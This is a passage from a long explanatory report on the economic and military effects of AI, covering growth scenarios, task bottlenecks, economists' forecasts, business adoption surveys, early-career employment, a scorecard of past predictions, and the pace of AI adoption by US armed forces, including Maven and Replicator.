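|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
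| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because investors build more data centres and other equipment. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about the same as they would without AI, because the economy is 32% larger but their share of it is 45% instead of 60%.

The wage results depend heavily on how easily investors can supply more capital, which nobody has measured well for AI. In the extreme scenario, average wages could be anywhere from 9% lower to 30% higher than without AI, depending only on the value assumed for this factor.

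All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, that AI affects 14% of work and people use it for 10% of that, or 1.4% of all work. With a cost saving of 0.35, the formula gives a productivity gain of about 0.3% so far, which would be very hard to detect in national statistics. To reach the 2030 figures, the share of work done with AI would have to double about every 28 months in the modest scenario, every 14 months in the substantial one and every nine or ten months in the extreme one. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures are compatible with very different outcomes.

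Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page about the model, lists criticisms from outside economists who read a draft. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible. More than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

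### Why the slowest task matters most

Most products require several kinds of work, so speeding up one of them has a limited effect on output. A company that designs and installs heating systems, for example, might have half its workers on each task. If AI made design ten times faster but couldn't fit a boiler, better designs would save the installers some time, but more design couldn't replace installation.

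Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the slow one holds back the rest. Korinek and colleagues use σ = 0.5. For two tasks that cost the same to begin with, output is then

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the amounts of design and installation, compared with before. Ten times as much design with the same installation gives 2 / (0.1 + 1) = 1.82, so output rises by 82%. This is the same calculation as for AI research when AI does half the work. The company can do better if designers retrain as installers, as the third column shows. The last column shows output if σ were 1.

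| Speed of design | Output, σ = 0.5, workers stay put | Output, σ = 0.5, workers can move | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.31 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.31 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | Unlimited |

The choice of σ hardly matters for AI that doubles the speed of a task, but for AI that makes the task 100 times faster, it determines whether output triples or rises tenfold. Economists who agree almost exactly about the effect of today's AI can therefore disagree widely about the effect of much better AI.

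Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios paper, has also studied σ with Christopher Tonetti. According to Korinek and colleagues, Jones and Tonetti used evidence on how easily firms replace workers with capital to set limits on σ, then assumed a value below 0.5. A value that low would make bottlenecks even tighter than in the table. But the evidence comes from past technologies, and the 0.5 traces back to a comparison of just three broad groups of occupations. Companies might also find new ways around a bottleneck if the reward were large enough, for example by designing heating systems that need less installation.

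Bottlenecks also shift workers and spending towards tasks that are hard to speed up. If design became 100 times faster and workers moved freely, 91% of the company's workers would be installers. The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern in whole economies, where spending shifts towards activities such as health care and education whose productivity is hard to raise. The OECD lowers its growth forecast to account for this.

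Shenk suggests using wages to test whether AI is still limited to easy tasks. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses, teachers and tradespeople stay valuable, he writes, Acemoglu is right. But this test may not distinguish between the forecasts, because a fall in copywriters' pay shows only that AI can do their work, not how much other work it can do. In the extreme scenario, office workers' pay also falls and electricians' pay rises by a third, while the economy grows by 15% in a year.

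A bottleneck disappears if AI learns to do the slow task as well, which is how growth becomes explosive in some models. In 2024 Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which AI could do all work within 20 years, and growth reached about 18% a year. The 2026 scenarios leave out robots, which is one reason they stop at 2030.

### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people from October 2025 to February 2026, asking for growth forecasts under three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but AI didn't have to be widely used for it.

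| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; washing dishes as fast as a person | 47.4% | 2.6% a year |
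| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks better than people; helping in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% a year |

Respondents also gave an overall forecast that took every possibility into account.

| Group | People in the sample | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy specialists | 52 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
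| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 401 | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress more likely than not, yet their overall forecast barely differs from recent American growth of about 2.4%. They most often attributed this to slow and uneven adoption, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

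The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues is far above these forecasts partly because it covers only the final year. Averaged over 2025–29, their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios imply growth of roughly 2.3%, 3.7% and 7.9% a year. The economists' overall forecast is therefore close to the modest scenario, and their forecast for rapid progress is a little below the substantial one.

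Even so, 3.3% growth is low for a world in which AI does most physical work better than people. Robots that capable would remove many of the bottlenecks that limit growth in the other model. Slow adoption could explain a low figure before 2030, since the economists expected people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours by then, even with rapid progress. It explains 3.5% growth in the late 2040s less well, because the technology would have been available for some twenty years. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on historical growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

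### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree much more about how fast AI will improve than about the economics. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. They separated disagreement between economists from each economist's own uncertainty, and uncertainty about which scenario will happen from uncertainty about growth within a scenario. For this calculation, they combined the slow and moderate scenarios.

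| Source of variation in the growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of capable AI is about 50 times as important as disagreement about its arrival. Both are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty.

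Combining two scenarios makes an economist who expects slow progress and another who expects moderate progress appear to disagree about economics. Judging from the spread of their answers, this probably accounts for only one or two of the 16.1 points. The scenarios also bundled software with robots, so two people could both choose "rapid" while imagining different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but found that respondents' written explanations were fairly consistent.

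A more serious limit is that the result depends on how much difference respondents think AI makes. If two economists agree about everything except the probability of rapid progress, then

gap between their forecasts = difference in probability × extra growth if progress is rapid

A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so this 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by 0.13 points. If rapid progress added six points, roughly as in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the same difference would change the forecast by about 0.8 points. Variance depends on the square of the extra growth, so disagreement about whether rapid progress will happen would then contribute 36 times as much to the variance in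 forecasts, nearly as much as disagreement about its effects.

The finding therefore describes people who already doubt that very capable AI would transform growth. It may not hold for those who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although the researchers adjusted for experience and location.

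Some later evidence supports the finding. Another expert panel that answered similar questions in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely but made much the same economic forecasts. Cunningham may still be right about the published models, whose assumptions about AI itself vary far more than they did in this survey. Acemoglu assumed AI would affect less than 5% of tasks within ten years, while Korinek and Suh assumed it would do all of them within twenty.

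## How fast businesses have adopted AI, against predictions

Growth forecasts depend on how much of the economy's work people do with AI. Surveys can already measure part of that, but their results differ widely. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, while *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 69% for firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

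### Why the adoption rates differ

Part of the gap comes from the wording of the survey question. The Census Bureau surveys American employers every two weeks, and until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". A shop that used AI only to answer customers' emails could reasonably have said no. The economist Nathan Goldschlag, who gives a similar example, reports that 10% of firms said yes in September 2025. The bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes in the first survey. Among manufacturers, the share rose from about 5% to 12% when the question changed, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

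The bureau has since changed the wording again after an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The new wording seems to have made little difference to the results. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running record by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the sector's AI use at 24.6% in early October 2026, just before the change, and at 24.2% and 25.0% in the two surveys after it.

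Adoption rates also depend on whether one counts firms or employees, because most firms are tiny but most people work for larger ones. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. Those with 250 or more make up only 0.9% of firms, but they employ 56% of workers and use AI much more. If nine firms with 10 employees each don't use AI and one with 110 employees does, only 10% of the firms have adopted AI, but 55% of the employees work for an adopter.

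Allen thinks the estimates probably differ mainly because the surveys reach different firms and count them differently. The American part of the executives' survey puts adoption at 78%, weighted by employment, which is 60 points above the Census figure of 18%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census Bureau researchers, reports that weighting the Census answers by employment raises that figure only to 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points, so most of the gap must have other causes.

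The gap between the surveys may partly reflect what counts as AI. By the executives' answers, only 54% of American workers are at firms that use language models, so much of the 78% reflects other tools. Executives may also know more about their firm's AI than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10–11% of respondents answer "do not know", or they may feel pressure to say they use it. Only about 10% of businesses answered the Census Bureau's detailed questions about AI, so those that did may not be typical.

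The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in its member countries used AI in 2025, but over 35% did in Denmark, Finland and Sweden. Its average excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. The 86% figure in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of business owners who had been through the bank's own training programme, so they were not a random sample.

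| Source | Date | Who or what it counts | Using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | December 2025 | American employers | 18% |
| Census Bureau | 1 November 2026 | American employers, asked about "Super Intelligence" | 25% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | American workers whose employer uses AI | 32% |
| OECD | 2025 | Firms with at least ten employees | 20% |
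| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 – January 2026 | Firms in four countries, according to executives | 69% |
| American part of the executives' survey | November 2025 | American workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | Owners who had taken its small-business programme | 86% |

Allen recommends using the Census figure for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many workers have access to it. The change over time within one survey is more useful for judging a forecast than the level in any survey.

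### People adopted it before firms did

Consumers took up AI faster than companies did. In 2025, 37% of people in OECD countries used generative AI, while 20% of firms used any AI, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). Among people aged 16–24, 68% used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 55–74. In the United States, about half the population used it outside work by November 2025.

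Personal use of chatbots can mislead forecasters in both directions. Someone who sees friends and family using them may overestimate how quickly companies have changed. But workers also bring the habit to their jobs, so someone who ignores personal use may underestimate adoption. Joël Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told Global News that much adoption inside organisations doesn't come from the top, because people use AI once their employer gives them access and some rules. He also says Canadian businesses are adopting AI more slowly than American ones, although 41% of Canadians use it more than once a week.

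Most people who use AI at work don't use it every day. In November 2025, 41% of American workers had used generative AI for their jobs, and 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports that Gallup's February 2026 survey found 50% using AI at work and 13% using it daily. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports that a European Central Bank survey found 44% of employed people in the euro area using AI at least weekly and about 18% using it daily.

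Over the year to November 2025, the share of American workers who used generative AI rose from 31% to 41%, and the share who used it daily rose from about 9% to 12%. Daily users were 29% of all users at both dates, so the typical user was apparently not using it more often.

Executives don't use AI much either. More than two-thirds of those Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours, just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

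In the Census Bureau study by Bonney and colleagues, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in only one to three business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of adopters said AI only helped workers with their tasks and didn't replace or create any. Among firms where it did replace tasks, 71% said it replaced only a small number. Even among the enthusiastic businesses in the Goldman Sachs sample, only 18% of those using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

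### Software companies and shops

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI adoption at 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software publishers, and around 14% in retail. Adoption is similarly uneven across the OECD, where 57.3% of information and communication technology firms used AI in 2025, compared with 19.1% of manufacturers, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

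AI suits programming partly because code is easy to test. A shop can use the same model to write advertisements, but people still have to unload the lorry and stack the shelves. This fits the Census Bureau's finding that firms are least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing.

In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the national rate. The gradual-adoption view would suggest that the sector should lag, because mistakes in health care can be so serious. Nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. As with the survey of doctors, though, much of the sector's AI use may be for note-taking rather than diagnosis.

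### Extending the curve

The Census series is now long enough for a rough extrapolation. About 18% of American firms used AI in mid-December 2025 and about 22% in early August 2026, eight months later. On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the quantity ln(A/(K − A)) rises by the same amount, r, every year. If every firm eventually adopts AI, K is 100% and

r = [ln(0.22/0.78) − ln(0.18/0.82)] / (8/12) ≈ 0.38 a year

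At this rate, adoption would take ln(0.78/0.22) / 0.38, or about 3.4 years, to rise from 22% to 50%, reaching that level around the end of 2029. It would reach 90% after about 9 years, in 2035. The climb from 12% to 88% that Griliches used as a yardstick would take nearly eleven years, longer than in either of his examples.

Not every firm will necessarily adopt AI, however. The table fits the same two observations with lower ceilings.

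| Ceiling | r per year | Years from August 2026 to 50% of firms | Years to 90% of firms | Share of firms in August 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.38 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 65% |
| 80% | 0.40 | 3.7 | Never | 59% |
| 60% | 0.45 | 4.8 | Never | 51% |
| 40% | 0.60 | Never | Never | 38% |

The choice of ceiling barely affects the forecast for August 2027, which is between 28% and 29% in every row, but it changes the forecast for 2031 by 27 points.

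The latest figures give some evidence against the lowest ceiling, 40%. With that ceiling, growth should be fastest when adoption is at 20% and then slow down, but adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points between mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026 and by 4.8 points in the following five and a half months. In October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees across all sectors were using AI, and their rate was still rising. The information sector had shown a hint of a ceiling near 40% in the spring, when use had not risen significantly since December and only about 42% of firms in the sector expected to be using AI six months later.

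The rate is uncertain too. Adoption rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, which gives r ≈ 0.50 if the ceiling is 100%. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by the end of 2028, a year earlier than in the first calculation, and 90% would by 2033. The OECD's figures, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025, give a rate of about 0.43, between the first calculation's rate and 0.50.

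All these dates are for any use of AI in the previous two weeks, however slight.

### Effects on productivity

Carollo and colleagues review the American evidence and conclude that AI's effects on productivity and the labour market have been small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute most of the increase to factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

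Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026, with the help of central banks. Asked about the previous three years, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's labour productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but executives might easily miss a small one. If everyone used AI for the same 1.5 hours a week as the executives, and each of those hours was 25% more productive, overall productivity would rise by 0.9%. Sales per employee can move by more than that when prices change or a large order arrives late. The question also covered three years, and many firms had barely begun using AI for much of that time.

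In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93% of owners who used AI said it had a positive impact on their business, though 84% reported no change in their workforce. An owner who spends an hour less on paperwork will probably call that a benefit, but it won't raise sales per employee unless the owner uses the hour to sell something.

Coding is the best place to look for a larger effect, since AI does so much of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. The smaller rise in releases would make sense if writing code were roughly a third of the work behind them. Making that third 2.8 times as fast, while reviewing, testing and deciding what to build took as long as before, would raise output by about 30%. Downloads also depend on customer demand,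 which faster programming does not increase.

Some firms may still be preparing for larger changes, as the J-curve would predict. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared firms' reasons for adopting AI before 2020 with what later happened in their industries. They often found no clear connection, although AI use was associated with more intensive research and development. These firms used much older AI, so their experience is only a rough guide to how language models will affect firms.

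### The argument over young workers

The most disputed finding is about early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and tracked employment by age group. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

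The 19% is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to its starting level, employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% below that in the less exposed group (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). About half the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap on the same measure was 15%.

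Several details suggest that AI contributed to the fall in young people's employment. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to help with a task. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, and the number leaving has changed little. Base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way.

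But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not call this a causal estimate. Employment in the exposed occupations had already moved differently around the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Rising interest rates may also have contributed, because firms that borrow less hire less. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, estimates that changes in monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in early-career employment through mid-2025, but finds no evidence that they explain the rapid drop in hiring at the most exposed firms.

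Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the overall evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, finds no widespread displacement, though it reports a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers. The unemployment rate for new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, and SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, thinks AI may be partly responsible.

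It is plausible that AI has affected the hiring of young workers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Weak productivity figures don't rule it out, because a firm can stop hiring juniors when it expects AI to do their work, even if AI hasn't yet done much of it.

### How the predictions have turned out

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. He didn't limit the claim to his own company, and for programmers in general it was wrong at both deadlines, September 2025 and March 2026. He was right about the direction, at least for AI companies, but badly overestimated how quickly everyone else would follow.

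Sam Altman was more cautious, writing in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Companies did begin selling agents that could carry out long coding tasks, so the first claim is defensible, but the second is not, because nine in ten executives saw no effect on productivity. Because he wrote "might", the prediction wasn't strictly false, but a reader planning for 2025 would have expected far more than happened.

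Businesses have predicted their own use of AI much better. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that their six-month forecasts were within two percentage points of the outcome on average, though the errors varied greatly between industries. Firms at first overestimated how fast adoption would rise, and later underestimated it. Their more recent forecasts have been close, and TechInformed gives the one for the second quarter of 2026 as an example. An error of two points is still large when only 5% of firms use AI, and firms have the advantage of knowing what they are about to buy.

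Claims that adoption was stalling have been less accurate. In September 2025, Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, published a chart suggesting that AI use at large companies was declining, from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, use at those companies then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Forecasts that firms would hand over work to AI slowly have been more accurate, since most adopters still use it for only a few tasks, with software the main exception.

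| Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Did not happen |
| Altman, January 2025: first agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Agents on sale, but little effect on output |
| American firms, third quarter of 2023: number using AI grows by more than a quarter | Early 2024 | Grew by 14% |
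| American firms, fourth quarter of 2025: over 20% will use AI | Second quarter of 2026 | Just over 21% |
| American firms, early 2026: about 22% will use AI | Autumn 2026 | 24.6% in early October |
| Executives, around the end of 2025: AI raises productivity by 1.4% and cuts employment by 0.7% | Around the end of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Not yet due |
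| OECD, November 2026: large firms' AI use could be nearly 80% above the average firm's | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Acemoglu, 2024: firms use AI for 23% of the work it could affect | 2034 | Not yet due |

The executives' forecast amounts to about 0.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year, well above Acemoglu's forecast but only a third of Goldman Sachs's. American executives expected productivity gains of 2.25% over the three years. Employees disagree with executives about AI's effect on jobs, and American workers expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

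Amodei's warning about entry-level work is the most dramatic prediction still unresolved. According to *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026), he also said unemployment could reach 10–20% within five years. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations provides a rough check on the entry-level warning. If that employment kept falling at its average pace since November 2022, it would be about 22% below its starting level in May 2030, less than half the drop he described. For the warning to come true, the decline would have to accelerate sharply, which he expects AI to cause.

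Some technology leaders have set a shorter deadline. ITPro's *CEOs aren't seeing any AI productivity gains* reports that they expect AI to destroy white-collar work within two years. The article covers the executives' survey, which came out in February 2026, so the deadline is 2028 at the earliest. On the faster of the two extrapolations from the Census data, about four in ten American firms would be using AI at all by then.

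## How fast armed forces, intelligence services and cyber operators have adopted AI

Business surveys don't cover armed forces, intelligence services or cyber operators. An army has no customers to lose to competitors and can go decades without fighting the kind of war it prepares for, so it can put off a useful change for longer than most firms, but it can also change very quickly once a war starts. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States and Ukraine, because few other governments publish much about how their forces use AI.

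### Two explanations of military adoption

Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that the cost of a military innovation and the reorganisation it requires determine how fast it spreads. Cost depends partly on whether armed forces can buy a commercial product or have to develop their own. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a force regards as its main task, or lowers the standing of an elite group such as an air force's fighter pilots.

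The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It had the best battleships in the world, so it first imagined using carriers to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a floating airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz thinks leading forces are especially prone to the British navy's mistake, because it is hard to argue for disruption to people who believe they are already ahead.

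Horowitz, who later worked at the Pentagon, thought that if armed forces could adapt commercial AI, it would spread quickly and weaker countries might narrow the gap with the leaders. If the important systems came out of secret military research, or needed computing power that only rich countries could afford, he thought the leaders would pull further ahead.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, expect AI to spread through armed forces broadly, late and by way of the civilian economy, as electricity did. Engineers developed the industrial dynamo in the 1870s. Armies and navies then used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, submarines and firing guns. Many of these were small improvements whose benefits added up slowly. By 1914 only about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position, and Ding and Dafoe date the end of the process to the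 Second World War. Electricity also strengthened armed forces indirectly, since electrified factories could produce more weapons.

Ding and Dafoe argue that the forces that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered jamming enemy radio in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to support much more. Russian electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Ding and Dafoe also compare how the two countries adopted submarines, a much narrower technology of the same period, to check that Russia's forces weren't simply slow to adopt anything new.

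Ding and Dafoe therefore doubt that commercial AI will let weaker forces catch up. An army that buys one AI system has not adopted AI, just as an army that bought one dynamo had not electrified. Their theory and Horowitz's mostly explain different things. Horowitz's better explains why one use of AI spreads faster than another within the same force, while theirs covers differences between countries over decades.

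### Targeting and intelligence analysis

American forces have adopted AI fastest for finding and ranking targets. Their main tool for this is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which identifies objects in images and helps staff process targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US agency that analyses satellite images. According to the official, staff could process fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with its image recognition, and 5,000 after Palantir added Anthropic's Claude.

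The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of its 2026 air campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures are right, staff could process targets about 15 times as fast as forces were striking them. Finding targets was no longer the slow step, so speeding it up further would have added little. Steckler also points out that the United States struggled to get the results it wanted from the bombing.

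Maven fits Horowitz's theory well because it changed the work of staff officers but left pilots and commanders in their usual roles. Even so, it took nine years to reach this scale after the Pentagon started it in 2017.

Maven's accuracy is harder to judge. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that it identified objects correctly 60% of the time in 2024 tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven may have improved considerably since then, but the government has published no newer figures. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. A headquarters would need 83 people doing nothing else to give each decision five minutes of human attention.

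Israel's use of AI in Gaza shows what can happen when human review doesn't keep up. *+972 Magazine* reported that a system called Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. Officers put the system's error rate at 10%, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military disputes parts of this account.

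Much less is public about how intelligence services use AI for other work. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of security practitioners, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that 73% named intelligence analysis and early warning among the functions that could benefit most. Respondents mostly hoped AI would sift the large volumes of material analysts never have time to read. The survey didn't measure how many analysts already use AI this way.

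### Replicator and the helicopter pilots

In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator, a programme to give American forces several thousand cheap autonomous drones and other vehicles within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline of August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones, which cost roughly $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Most expendable drones used there cost less than $1,000.

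Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was largely to blame. The programme had no budget of its own. Its leaders hoped to move faster by using money the army, navy and air force already had, but those services then insisted on using their existing contracts. A committee from the services chose the drones, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead.

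The Pentagon has since merged such offices and abolished its slow process for approving requirements. But it has also lost about 8% of its civilian staff, and Steckler warns that companies may now be less sure what to build.

Money and paperwork explain less of what happened when the US Army tried to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. In Iraq in 2006, an experimental unit that combined drones and helicopters raised its mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to its commander. When the army expanded the idea in 2014, it treated the drone as an extra pair of eyes for the helicopter crew. The army kept the programme until 2025, even though the Shadow was becoming obsolete and some units went to war without theirs.

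Steckler, a former army aviation officer, writes that his squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the pairing. The army had used drones to support the weapon its senior officers had started their careers with, much as the British navy first planned to use carriers.

### The 2026 strategy and its chatbot

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum (Department of War, 2026) set up seven priority projects, ranging from drone swarms to AI agents for office work. Each had to give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. He created a board that meets monthly and can waive any rule that isn't written into law.

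The department missed the July deadline for the demonstrations, according to Kane and Chaudhry, and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status. Some projects may be nearly finished, or secret. But the silence is a bad sign, because Hegseth had chosen short deadlines and demonstrations by real users to show that the department could now move quickly.

One of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, had already started. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the department launched the platform, which offers commercial chatbots, in December 2025 for its 3 million personnel. That figure is the number of people the platform is meant to serve, and it doesn't show how many use it or for what. If 13% of them used it daily, the share Gallup found among American workers, GenAI.mil would have about 390,000 daily users, many of whom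 might be using it for routine tasks such as drafting emails.

Hegseth ordered his AI office to measure both how much the military uses AI and how that use affects its missions, and said future funding would depend mainly on the results. Use is much easier to measure than effects, so an office that wants to keep its budget has a reason to make its staff log in to AI tools.

The 30-day target also conflicts with the department's security checks. Before software can run on a government network, officials must certify that it is safe, which can take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported that certification took less than six months. By the time a model is certified, its developer has usually replaced it. Kane and Chaudhry recommend provisional certificates with continuous monitoring, but they want a separate and stricter check on whether a model does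 what its seller claims.

The department now has less capacity for that second check. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since stopped overseeing nearly 100 programmes.

| Plan | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Several thousand autonomous systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Seven priority projects | First demonstrations by July 2026 | Deadline missed |
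| GenAI.mil | Chatbots for 3 million personnel | Launched in December 2025; the headcount shows access, not use |
| New commercial models | In service within 30 days of release | Security certification alone can take 12–18 months |
| Three testing and oversight measures authorised by Congress for 2026 | Various deadlines, all passed by August | None set up |

Military leaders have sometimes made such problems worse while trying to solve them. In 2025 the Pentagon placed its AI office under its research and engineering branch to speed up adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warned that the move would signal to the forces that AI wasn't ready and would add layers of bureaucracy. The missed demonstrations are consistent with that warning, though they could have other causes.

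### The dispute with Anthropic

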